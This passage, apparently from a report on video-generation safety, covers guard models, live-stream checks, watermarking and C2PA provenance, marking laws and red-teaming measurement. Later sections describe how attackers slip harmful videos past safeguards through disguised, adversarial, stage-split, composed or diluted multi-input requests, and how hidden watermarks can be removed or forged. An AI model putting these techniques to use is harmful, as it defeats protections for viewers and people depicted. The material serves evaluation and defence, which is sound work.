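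GuardReasoner-Omni scored 89.9 on surveillance footage of crimes, but its lowest video score was on SafeSora, whose clips come from video generators. Good results on camera footage may therefore not carry over to generated clips. Sound is also difficult. OmniGuard-7B scored 87.8 on harmful prompts that a speech synthesizer read aloud, but only 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. The synthesized prompts are probably much easier because all the harm is in the words.

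### When the policy changes

A guard model can take a written policy as input and still make little use of it. SafeWatch's accuracy fell from about 72 percent to 64.5 percent when Chen and colleagues tested it on policies that exempted one subcategory. It fell almost as far, to 64.7 percent, when they only reordered and rephrased the rules, so unfamiliar wording alone may explain most of the drop.

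*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with still images. It combined 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test cases, and almost every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A medical education service might allow a photograph of a naked patient, for example, while a family service has to block it. The paper's "policy shift score" uses pairs of cases in which one policy allows an image and another forbids it, and counts a pair only if the model gets both right. If half the cases are violations, a model that blocks everything still gets an F1 of about 67, but its policy shift score is zero.

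| Model | F1 | Policy shift score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

The specialized guards scored worst on policy shifts. GuardReasoner-VL, a text-and-image model related to GuardReasoner-Omni, often recognized risky content but rarely changed its verdict when the rules changed. General models did better, probably because they have more training in following varied instructions. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's policy shift score rose from 4.8 to about 70 in its first training stage, in which it learned to judge images under written policies whose order and labels the researchers shuffled. A second stage used matched pairs, in which the same image passes under one policy and fails under another,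 and added only about two points.

Reasoning had mixed effects. An untrained 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved its policy shift score from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, but its time per image rose from about 0.1 seconds to 13. PolicyShiftGuard-7B reached an F1 of 64.6 when trained with written reasoning and 76.9 when trained on short verdicts. Training on short verdicts under varied policies therefore seems more worthwhile than longer deliberation, at least for images. *SingGuard* (2026) uses both approaches for text and images, with quick verdicts on clear cases and rule-by-rule analysis when the policy is complex or has changed.

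Anyone who edits a guard's policy should test the edit before relying on it. For example, a developer that starts allowing sword fights could keep a few dozen clips whose correct verdict changes under the new rule, and run the guard on them with both the old and new policies. Clips of obvious beheadings and birthday parties wouldn't show whether the guard applies the new rule, because their correct verdicts stay the same.

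Past decisions can also help a guard keep up. ByteDance's system stores about 100,000 earlier violations and gives its model the three most similar ones with each new video to judge. In simulated tests, this raised the share of previously missed violations it caught from 51.1 to 53.6 percent but lowered precision from 85.4 to 78.3 percent. ByteDance built the system for uploaded videos, where cost matters a lot. Yang and colleagues report that their captioning model costs about $180 per million videos to run, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

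### Checking a live stream

With live generation, the viewer sees each frame before anyone can check the complete clip. Runway's system, which McDowell described in September 2026, therefore checks frames during the stream, halts it if necessary, and checks the full video before download. It also checks the prompt and any uploads before the stream starts, and must do so quickly because the user expects it to start immediately.

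Runway checks the stream with CoPE-B, a guard model from Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per decision, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than half a second on average, during which the viewer may see up to 12 frames at 24 frames per second. Some reviews will take longer. The viewer also sees whatever appears between sampled frames. McDowell expects prohibited content that passes the input check to stay visible for less than a second. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped the most problematic material, and the prohibited content that briefly appeared came from borderline prompts.

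The share of bad clips a filter blocks, the usual measure, is misleading for live streams because a guard that stops a stream just after its last harmful frame gets full credit, even though viewers have already received every harmful frame. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) instead measures exposure, the number of harmful frames that viewers receive before the guard acts. In tests on 599 streams, combining low-compute checks with a compute-intensive video model reduced average exposure from 46.25 frames to 2.35. The video model scored only a fifteenth as many harmless frames as it would have if it had checked every segment. Replacing it with a frame detector added almost six frames of exposure, which suggests that the order of events matters in live video too.

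False alarms are more disruptive in a live stream, because a halt ends the scene while the user is still directing it. The risk of one also grows with the length of the stream. If a guard checks two frames per second with the 0.1 percent error rate used above, a one-minute stream has an 11 percent chance of being wrongly halted. Pausing the picture while a slower model checks whether the violation is real would keep many users from losing their work, and the rest would need a way to appeal.

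A short delay could remove most of the remaining exposure. If the service showed each frame two seconds after generating it, a half-second review would usually finish before the viewer saw the frame. Live television has long used such a delay. People who only watch would hardly notice it, but people who steer the scene would wait two seconds to see the effect of every instruction. Runway's results suggest a compromise in which the service delays the stream only for borderline prompts.

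## Marking videos as AI-generated

A mark of origin that stays with a clip can help a viewer who later finds the clip under a false caption, like the warehouse fire described earlier. Filters can't help at that point. Developers use four kinds of mark.

| Mark | What finding it shows | Who can check | How it is usually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Someone put the logo there, probably the generator | Any viewer | Cropping or retouching |
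| Signed C2PA metadata | The developer signed a record of origin for this exact file | Anyone with checking software | Uploading, converting, screen recording |
| Hidden watermark | The picture or sound contains the developer's pattern | Anyone with access to the detector | Heavy compression, deliberate removal |
| Search index | The clip closely matches one that the developer generated | The developer | Edits large enough to prevent a match |

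For Sora 2, OpenAI promised C2PA metadata on every video from its own apps, a moving visible watermark on downloads, and internal detection tools. By March 2026, many of the visible watermarks also included the creator's name, and OpenAI was using reverse-image and audio search to trace clips back to Sora.

The visible watermark is the only mark that works without software, but it is also the easiest to fake, because anyone can paste a logo onto real footage. A mayor filmed taking a bribe could circulate a copy with a Sora logo and dismiss the recording as AI-generated. Fake logos might also fool detection software. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tests whether detectors recognize generated footage or merely the watermarks that often come with it. Its 6,500 videos include AI clips with their watermarks removed and authentic clips with fake ones added.

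A developer can use a search index to identify videos it generated without adding anything to the files. It stores a compact fingerprint of each clip it generates, much like the perceptual hashes used to find known abuse images, and later looks for a close match to a suspect clip. But the developer has to keep a record of everything its users make, and outsiders have to trust the result it reports. Real footage may also be wrongly identified as AI-generated. If a user uploads a real video and changes only the sky, the original may match the fingerprint of the edited copy.

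### Signing and checking a C2PA record

C2PA, a standard also known as Content Credentials, is named after the industry group that oversees it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When the generator finishes a clip, the developer's software writes a record that AI made it, often with the model and the time. The software adds a hash of the file's contents to the record, signs the record with a private key that only the developer holds, and stores the record and signature in the file. It also stores a certificate that identifies the developer and contains the matching public key.

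A program checks the clip by computing the hash again and comparing it with the original. If the two hashes differ, someone changed the file after the developer signed it. The program then uses the public key to verify the signature and checks whether a recognized authority issued the certificate.

OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a checker that accepts images and audio but not video. For an image, it reports the C2PA record as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. In the C2PA standard, a valid record has a correct hash and signature, and a trusted one also has a certificate from a recognized authority. The checker attributes an image to OpenAI only if the record is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and mentions AI generation. The last condition matters because cameras and editing programs can sign records too. A platform that treated every C2PA record as a sign of AI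 would mislabel genuine photographs.

A valid C2PA record doesn't show that the events in a video really happened. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA isn't built to look for signs of deepfakes. If someone films a staged robbery with a camera that signs its files, the record will correctly identify the camera but won't show that the robbery was staged.

The record is also fragile, because recompressing the video changes the hash. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed record, but many programs and platforms discard the old one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes of loss.

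### Hiding a watermark across frames

A hidden watermark consists of small changes to the picture or sound that people don't notice. According to Google DeepMind, videos made by Gemini Omni Flash contain Google's version, SynthID. Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI work with Google on SynthID, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026). OpenAI uses it for images and, since July 2026, for audio. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the version for still images, which adds the mark after generation, so it works with any generator.

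*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four published methods for marking video. The developer chooses a string of bits, such as 96 zeros and ones. In three of the methods, an encoder network then alters the finished frames so that a matching decoder can recover the string. StegaStamp marks every frame as a separate image, while VideoSeal marks frames at regular intervals and spreads the changes to neighboring frames.

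The fourth method, VideoShield, builds the string into the random noise the generator starts from. Reading the string requires running the generation process backward to estimate that noise. This took about 11 seconds per video, compared with less than 0.05 seconds for VideoSeal, so reading the string would be expensive for a platform that receives millions of uploads.

To detect a mark, the decoder estimates each bit, and the detector counts how many match the developer's string. An unmarked video should match about 48 of 96 bits by chance, so the threshold has to be well above that. Jiang and colleagues required 67 matches for the two methods with 96-bit marks. If each bit from an unmarked video is like a coin toss, the false-alarm rate is the chance of at least 67 heads in 96 tosses:

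false-alarm rate = [C(96, 67) + C(96, 68) + … + C(96, 96)] / 2⁹⁶ ≈ 0.0066 percent.

Here C(96, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 96. The result is about one video in 15,000. A threshold of 66 would give a rate of about 0.015 percent, so 67 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below 0.01 percent. At 67, a platform that checked a million authentic videos a day would still wrongly flag about 66 of them.

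Real footage may not behave like coin tosses, so developers should also measure the false-alarm rate. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) measured it for watermarks on still images. For most methods, the researchers set a threshold meant to give a 1 percent rate on 100 unmarked images, then tested it on 500 others. The measured rates ranged from 0.8 to 3.4 percent. With only 100 images, a 1 percent threshold depends heavily on the one or two highest scores, so a developer needs a much larger sample of authentic video.

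A video detector also has to combine the results from many frames. Suppose it reads five frames, and an editor has replaced two of them with title cards. The three original frames match 78 bits each, and the title cards match 48 each. The average, 66, is too low for the detector to find the mark, but the median, 78, is high enough. In the VideoMarkBench tests, median-based methods still worked well when someone altered only some of the frames. Flagging a video once a set number of frames contained the mark was the hardest method to defeat by removing the mark, but the easiest to fool with a forged one.

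Neither the average nor the median would reveal a 15-second generated shot in a two-hour film, because the shot makes up only 0.2 percent of the frames. The detector could check each ten-second segment separately, but a two-hour film has 720 segments. Each segment has a 0.0066 percent chance of a false alarm, so a film with no AI in it would have about a 4.6 percent chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. Raising the threshold from 67 to 74 matching bits would bring that chance below 0.01 percent, but the detector would then miss more marks that compression had weakened.

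### What survives editing

Jiang and colleagues tested the hidden watermarks on 1,350 videos from Sora, Stable Video Diffusion and Hunyuan Video. On unedited files, the methods made almost no errors. Blurring the picture, averaging neighboring frames, swapping frames and deleting frames did little harm. Compression, which social platforms routinely apply to uploads, did more damage. At an MPEG-4 quality setting of 40, all four methods began to miss more marks.

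Cropping can remove a visible logo, though a logo that moves around the picture is harder to crop out than one in a corner. Cropping with software that doesn't support C2PA breaks or discards the signed record. A hidden watermark may survive because the encoder can repeat it across the picture, but OpenAI warns that cropping can weaken or erase the signals its checker detects.

Filming a screen with a phone is a harsher test because it adds glare, a tilted angle and a new frame rate. The phone creates a new file, so the original metadata is lost. A visible watermark should survive, since the phone films it too. VideoMarkBench did not test re-recording, so a developer should check whether a hidden watermark survives it before relying on one for news footage, which people often film from a screen.

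Deliberate attacks were far more effective than ordinary editing. For all three methods tested with full access to the detector, the researchers could remove or forge the mark on every video without spoiling the picture. With access only to the detector's outputs, they could still remove marks after enough queries, but forging them was much harder.

These results make it risky to distribute the detector itself. OpenAI runs its checker as an online service, limits the number of queries and withholds scores that would show attackers how close they are to fooling it. But in its July guidelines on the EU's marking rules, the European Commission (2026) prefers detectors that can run on people's own devices. Journalists could then check sensitive footage privately, but attackers might gain full access, which was enough to defeat those three methods. Until researchers have a method that withstands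 such attacks, a free online checker that deletes uploads immediately seems the better compromise.

### What platforms do with the marks

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested what happens to a video's signed C2PA record after an upload. The newspaper generated a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained the record, and posted the video on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip wasn't real, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

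A platform can read the record during the upload and show its own label, so viewers can still be informed after the record is removed. More platforms seem to have done this by March 2026. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share of AI content labeled |
|---|---|
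| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one-third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, so those platforms could already reliably label AI content whose marks they recognized. Some failures began with the generator. Meta, for example, did not appear to add C2PA metadata to images and videos from its own AI service. Labeling also depended on the upload device, so the same clip might get a label when posted from a laptop but not from a phone.

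### Why a missing mark proves little

Suppose a feed contains 100,000 clips, of which 10,000 are AI-generated. Half of the AI clips still have a readable mark, and the detector wrongly flags 0.01 percent of authentic clips. It flags 5,000 AI clips and 9 authentic ones, so 99.8 percent of flagged clips are AI-generated. Of the 94,991 unflagged clips, 5,000 (5.3 percent) are also AI-generated.

If a clip has a 10 percent chance of being AI-generated before anyone checks it for a mark, finding a mark makes it almost certain that the clip is AI-generated, while finding none only lowers the chance to 5 percent. A missing mark is even weaker evidence when a clip is meant to deceive, because its maker had a reason to remove the mark or choose an open-weight model that never adds one.

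OpenAI's checker therefore gives no verdict when it finds no marks. The file may have lost its marks, or it may come from an older model or another company's model. The message "No AI detected" would mislead many people, who would read it as "real". An accurate message is "We found no mark from our own models", and it should be followed by a note that the clip may still be AI-generated.

The strength of a positive result depends on the type of mark. A C2PA signature is strong evidence as long as the developer's key is secure. The strength of a hidden watermark depends on how hard it is to forge, and a visible logo on its own is weak evidence. A mark also covers only the material that contains it. If someone puts an AI-generated voice over authentic footage, the detector may correctly find a mark in the sound, but the pictures are still real. A checker should therefore report results for sound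 and pictures separately.

### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found labels effective at telling people that a clip is fake, according to The Washington Post. But a clip can affect people even when they know it is fake. Someone may accept that a video of an official destroying ballots is AI-generated and still trust the next election less.

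To measure that, an experiment has to ask about more than whether the clip is real. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the ballot video with a label, the same video without one, or no video, then ask everyone how honest they think the election was. The difference in answers between the people who saw the labeled video and those who saw no video would show how much the video influenced people despite the label.

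The same experiment should include genuine footage, since labels could reduce trust in that too. Indicator describes people dismissing true images as synthetic, and Bandara worries that people will come to distrust all video until someone authenticates it. Inconsistent labels could also create misplaced trust. If a platform labels two-thirds of AI clips, some viewers may take the remaining third for real.

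The label's wording probably matters too. "Altered or synthetic content" could apply to an invented riot or a harmless edit to a holiday video, and viewers who often see it on trivial edits may learn to ignore it. Massin similarly warns that too many overlapping AI labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to find the context they need. A label such as "AI changed what this speaker says" would be more useful, but only the developer or the uploader is likely to know enough to write it.

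### Marking law

| Place | Who has to act | Main duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers | Machine-readable marks and a way to detect them | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU | Professional users | A visible or audible label on deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| China | Generation services and platforms | Visible labels and file metadata, which platforms check | September 1, 2025 |
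| California | Large developers | A hidden mark, an optional visible one and a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| California | Large platforms | Showing users the available provenance data | January 1, 2027 |
| India | Generation services and platforms | Prominent labels and embedded provenance data | February 20, 2026 |

California's dates come from an amendment that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. According to The Washington Post, platforms will have to make information about AI generation or alteration "conspicuously available". A platform that removes C2PA data and shows nothing in its place, as most did in the newspaper's test, would have trouble meeting that requirement.

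The EU rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Developers of existing generators originally had to comply by August, but an amendment gave them until December. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026).

A voluntary code of practice gives the technical details. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) says that developers who sign the code must put digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark in each video. A search index is optional. They must also offer a detector, usually free, that doesn't keep the files people submit. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that Google,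 Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the video company Synthesia signed the section for developers.

By February 2, 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work with one another. Today, someone who finds a suspicious clip may have to try each developer's tool. OpenAI's public checker, for instance, checks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers have to mark both the pictures and the sound in a video, so someone who extracts a fake speech from a clip shouldn't end up with an unmarked recording. Open-source systems aren't exempt. Live video that nobody records may be exempt, but only if marking isn't technically feasible and viewers know that the video is AI-generated. A stream that users can download afterward would not qualify.

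The EU's definition of a deepfake covers realistic places and events that could plausibly exist, as well as real people. The warehouse fire could therefore count even if the building is invented, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity has to label it so that people can notice the label without special tools. Under the code, a video needs the label at the start and at regular intervals, which helps viewers who join late or see only an excerpt.

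The guidelines leave a large gap because someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to label it. The developer still has to mark the file, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve that mark, so viewers may see no label even when everyone has followed these rules. Large platforms have separate duties to reduce the risk of disinformation, and they could easily meet part of those duties by reading the developer's mark.

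### Clean files for filmmakers

A moving logo makes a clip unsuitable for a film. Like the first Sora, Sora 2 let some paying users download clips without the visible watermark. The Post reported that Sora 2's API added neither the visible watermark nor C2PA metadata.

Metadata and other hidden marks matter most for videos without a visible watermark, but videos with one should carry them too. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes a user's test in which Sora 2 downloads contained C2PA metadata only when they had no visible watermark. Cropping the watermark out of the other downloads would leave them with neither mark. OpenAI's promise to include metadata in every video was the right policy, because each mark can serve as a backup for the others.

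EU law gives filmmakers a fair amount of leeway. Only the final output of a closed production process needs marking. A film in which real actors perform in front of an AI-generated background doesn't normally count as a deepfake, but AI-generated or digitally de-aged actors may. In evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, filmmakers can disclose deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Garina notes that the code has no detailed guidance on how to do this, so a director can't be sure whether a line in the closing credits is enough. Someone who sees only a 20-second excerpt online would miss it.

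China's rules let a service provide a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labeling it. The service must keep records of who received the file for at least six months. This leaves the picture unaltered, and the records make misuse easier to trace. But honest filmmakers lose some privacy, and a fraudster with a stolen identity can still get a file without a visible label.

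Whether a video carries a visible mark should depend more on the clip than on the user's subscription. OpenAI kept the mark on every shared video made from a photograph of a real person, where the evidence of consent was weak. A developer could apply the same rule to clips that look like news or security footage, and let users remove the mark from obvious fantasy scenes. A filmmaker who needs an unmarked news report for a thriller could apply for approval, as Google's business customers do to depict celebrities.

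### A recommended set of marks

A general-purpose service should use all four marks, because each covers a failure of the others.

| Mark | When to use it | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark that moves | By default, and always for real people in uploaded photos and for realistic news-style footage without approval | Viewers who have no checking tool, and clips filmed from a screen |
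| Signed C2PA metadata | On every file, including clean downloads and API output | Forged logos and hidden marks, which can't reproduce the developer's signature |
| Hidden watermark in both picture and sound | On every file | Metadata lost during an upload, and logos that someone has cropped out |
| Search index of fingerprints | For every clip, with strict limits on access and storage time | Files that have lost all their other marks |

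The index should store fingerprints separately from account details, and the developer should link the two only for a serious complaint. In the EU, the Commission goes further in its guidelines and advises against processing information about a clip's creator for marking and detection. That would also be a reason to leave the creator's name out of the visible watermark, especially for political satire.

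Suppose someone crops the logo out of the marked warehouse fire video and posts it as footage of a burning polling station. The platform discards the metadata, but the hidden watermark may survive compression and trigger a label. If it doesn't, a reporter can send the clip to the developer, who searches the index and finds the original. That search could take hours, and the polls may have closed by then.

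## Red-teaming and measuring compliance

Even with careful rules and good filters, a developer may not know how often its system delivers forbidden videos or blocks permitted ones. Red-teamers look for weaknesses by trying to make the system break its rules. They pursue whatever works, so their success rate is a poor measure of how often the system fails in ordinary use. For the first Sora, OpenAI had testers in nine countries examine more than 15,000 generations, but a count of the violations among them would mostly reflect how persistently the testers exploited each weakness. Measuring compliance requires a fixed set of cases, and red-teamers are a good source of them.

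### From a rule to a set of tests

The violence rule drafted earlier has separate clauses on severe wounds, repeated injury to someone who can no longer resist, screams, public feeds, users under 18 and praise for real attacks. Each clause needs its own test cases, because a system could enforce the clause on wounds perfectly and ignore the one on screams.

Every violating test case should have a permitted partner that differs in one fact. For example, if a swordsman cuts a kneeling man again and again in the violating case, he could cut once and walk away in the permitted one. Without the permitted cases, a filter that blocked everything with a sword in it would get a perfect score on the sword cases.

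Testers then vary the inputs. A user can describe the duel in text, or supply part of it as a photograph, a video clip or an audio recording. These four kinds of input allow 15 combinations, so 20 pairs for a single clause become 300 pairs, or 600 cases. Translating the requests or spreading them over several edits adds more.

The people in the scene should vary too. For Veo 3, Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and sorted the results by perceived skin tone, age and gender. The model appeared to favor lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race. Testers could measure violence the same way, by running neutral prompts such as "a street protest" and counting how often the model adds blood.

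The next step is to generate every case with the safeguards off, which separates the safeguards' effect from the generator's own failures. Suppose a system delivers a violating video for 5 of 100 violating prompts, and the same generator without safeguards makes one for 40 of them. The safeguards then stopped 35 of 40, or 87.5 percent, rather than the 95 percent that the first result alone suggests. The generator itself failed on the other 60 prompts. A better generator would fail less often, leaving more violating videos for the safeguards to stop.

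Testers need to generate many videos per prompt, because each generation starts from different random noise. If a prompt leads to gore 5 percent of the time, a single try will probably miss it. The chance of seeing gore at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and testers need 59 tries to raise it to 95 percent.

Testers run the cases with the safeguards on, and graders compare each video with the written rule. If graders disagree about a video, the rule's wording probably needs work, but if an obvious wound gets through, the problem is probably the filter. Testers can't use this procedure for CSAM because they can't legally generate the violating cases.

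After making fixes, the developer has to retest the system on cases that nobody used to develop those fixes. OpenAI used red-teamers' findings on Sora 2 to tune its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds. A blocklist tuned on a set of prompts can block all of them and still miss a rephrased version. Google guards against this by having a separate team run its "assurance evaluations" on data that the model's developers don't use. The model team receives only high-level findings. Even these tests gradually become less reliable because the findings influence later training, so the separate team should replace some of the cases each time.

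### Sora 2's results

For Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts through red-teaming and ran them on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfill every request. OpenAI then graded the resulting videos and turned them into an automated test of its production safeguards.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
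| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

OpenAI calls the filter's recall "not_unsafe". A second measure, "not_overrefuse", is the percentage of harmless videos that the filter lets through, so subtracting it from 100 gives the rate of over-blocking. A developer can raise either number by letting the other fall, so the two together are much more informative than either alone.

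The trade-off is clearest in the self-harm row. OpenAI missed only 3 unsafe videos in 1,000 but blocked 54 harmless ones in 1,000, the most of any category. That seems defensible for a service open to teenagers, although the blocked videos may well include films about recovery.

These percentages describe videos that the generator made. In the product, input filters would stop some requests before generation, so the share of violating requests that succeed should be lower than the table suggests.

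### A million requests

As with the election filter for the first Sora, the share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common violations are. Suppose Sora 2 receives a million requests, 1 percent of them would produce forbidden violence, and the filter performs as in the violence row:

- violations that pass: 10,000 × 4.90% = 490
- violations blocked: 10,000 × 95.10% = 9,510
- permitted videos blocked: 990,000 × 3.00% = 29,700
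- share of blocks that are correct: 9,510 ÷ (9,510 + 29,700) ≈ 24%

About three out of four users blocked by the filter would have done nothing wrong. The filter still works well for viewers, since only about one in 2,000 delivered videos would break the rule.

| Share of requests that violate | Violations that pass | Permitted videos blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49 | 29,970 | 3% |
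| 1% | 490 | 29,700 | 24% |
| 10% | 4,900 | 27,000 | 78% |

The example is only illustrative, because OpenAI's rates come from adversarial prompts. The harmless videos in such a test probably look more like forbidden ones than ordinary videos do. A filter that has trouble classifying a video of a bloodless stabbing will have little trouble with one of a dog on a beach, so the rate of over-blocking in actual use is likely well below 3 percent. Recall is harder to predict, because casual users may be easier to catch than red-teamers, but determined attackers keep adapting after the test ends.

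The calculation still helps a developer decide what to improve. Raising recall from 95.1 to 97 percent would stop another 190 violent videos, while cutting over-blocking from 3 to 1 percent would let through another 19,800 permitted ones. Reducing over-blocking looks more valuable for violence between invented characters, but a developer should choose higher recall for sexual fakes of real people.

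### What 200 cases can show

The first Sora's safeguards caught 97.59 percent of violating samples in OpenAI's nudity test. With about 200 samples, that means roughly five misses, and a different 200 could easily have produced two misses or ten. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.9759 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 94 to 99 percent. The safeguards might miss anywhere from about 100 to more than 500 of 10,000 similar violating requests. A sample of 200 cases is far too small to justify the two decimal places in "97.59."

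Narrowing the margin of error to half a percentage point either way would take about 3,600 cases. Even if a filter misses nothing in n independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5 percent for 200 cases. A developer who wants evidence that fewer than one violation in 1,000 gets through needs about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the cases are independent. Two hundred prompts that reword the same ten scenes give much less information than 200 different scenes. The formula also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts. OpenAI drew its prompts from early users, red-teamers and GPT-4, and it is unclear how closely that mixture matched the requests Sora later received.

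### Benchmarks from text prompts to mixed inputs

Public benchmarks let outsiders compare generators on the same cases. T2VSafetyBench, which Miao and colleagues published in 2024, tested text prompts in 12 categories of risk. It suited the generators of its time, but it couldn't test whether a harmless prompt became harmful when paired with a particular photograph.

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a starting image to each text prompt. In the paper's example, a user uploads pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of them hugging. Neither the pictures nor the instruction would trigger a filter, but the video shows a meeting that never happened. The team had GPT-4 suggest scenes for ten categories of harm, searched image and video collections for matching pictures, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Where a scene needed two people, they cut figures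 out of separate photographs and placed them on a shared background. The final set has 392 text-image pairs.

The benchmark covered five generators, and GPT-4o scored several frames from each video for harm. CogVideoX had the highest average harm score, 44.5, and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest, 17.1. But Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest average for quality, which measured how well the video matched the prompt, with only 23.2 on violence. Its low harm score therefore probably came partly from rejected requests and from failing to show what the prompt described. All five models are now old, and about 40 pairs per category is a small sample, so the benchmark's method is more useful today than its ranking.

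*Multi2AV-Safety* covers every combination of two or more inputs among text, images, audio, and video. Its 11,024 attacks fall into five areas: violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, and politically sensitive content. The researchers ran the attacks on four generators and had three experts grade all 32,592 resulting videos. An attack succeeded if the video showed the specific harm the request was meant to produce.

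| Generator | Attacks tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 11,024 | 91.65% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 5,024 | 78.76% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 9,324 | 73.20% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 11,024 | 34.02% |

Seedance 2.0 was the only hosted service, and its figure includes ByteDance's commercial safeguards. The researchers ran LTX-2 themselves, so the comparison is between a protected product and a downloaded model. The gap doesn't show that Seedance's underlying network is safer.

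Seedance returned no video for 3,804 of the attacks, which the researchers counted as refusals. Of the 7,220 videos it did return, 3,750 (52 percent) were harmful in the intended way. Success rates also varied widely between combinations of inputs. Attacks using image, audio and video succeeded 5.54 percent of the time, while those using text, audio and video succeeded 65.87 percent of the time. A developer who tested only the first combination would think the service was nearly secure.

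### Four types of attack

The benchmark sorts attacks by how they express their aim. Direct requests state the aim, jailbreaks disguise it, and adversarial attacks alter an input so that a safeguard misclassifies that input. Temporal attacks divide an event into stages that look harmless separately. The last two columns below show how many of the requests two guard models flagged as harmful. Qwen3-Omni is a general-purpose model, and GuardReasoner-Omni is a smaller version of the specialized guard described earlier.

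| Type | Success on LTX-2 | Success on Seedance 2.0 | Caught by Qwen3-Omni | Caught by GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 96.22% | 31.18% | 73.82% | 85.93% |
| Jailbreak | 83.47% | 34.75% | 39.28% | 51.00% |
| Adversarial | 88.00% | 44.72% | 52.31% | 49.95% |
| Temporal | 88.00% | 42.07% | 48.83% | 52.14% |

On LTX-2, direct requests worked best. Disguising a request seems to make it less effective, perhaps because the generator has more trouble working out what to show. On Seedance, which has safeguards, disguised requests worked better than direct ones, so the benefit of getting past the safeguards outweighed that drawback. A developer that tests only direct requests will overestimate how well its model is protected.

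Each attack in the benchmark is a single request, but Sora's red-teamers also built up forbidden content over several edits. Anyone testing a conversational editor such as Gemini Omni therefore needs cases that run over a whole session.

### Harm made from harmless parts

The researchers classified each request by how many of its inputs would be harmful on their own. If none are, the harm is "composed", as with the two hugging candidates. If some but not all are, it is "diluted", and if all are, it is "full". The benchmark contains 1,450 composed, 7,224 diluted and 2,350 full attacks.

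Composed harm is the hardest test of a safeguard because even an accurate check of each file separately finds nothing. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded.

| Number of inputs | Attacks | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,200 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 24.3% |
| Three | 200 | 77.5% | 66.0% | 44.5% |
| Four | 50 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

Seedance did much worse as the number of inputs grew, while LTX-2 did better. This may be because LTX-2 has trouble combining four inputs into the intended scene, whereas Seedance combines them well but its safeguards fail to assess them as a whole. The last row has only 50 attacks, so the interval for Seedance's 74 percent runs from about 60 to 84 percent, but even the low end is far above its result for two inputs.

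A simpler way to get harmful content past guards is to dilute it. When the researchers left the harmful input unchanged but surrounded it with more harmless ones, Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79 to 60 percent and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73 to 56 percent.

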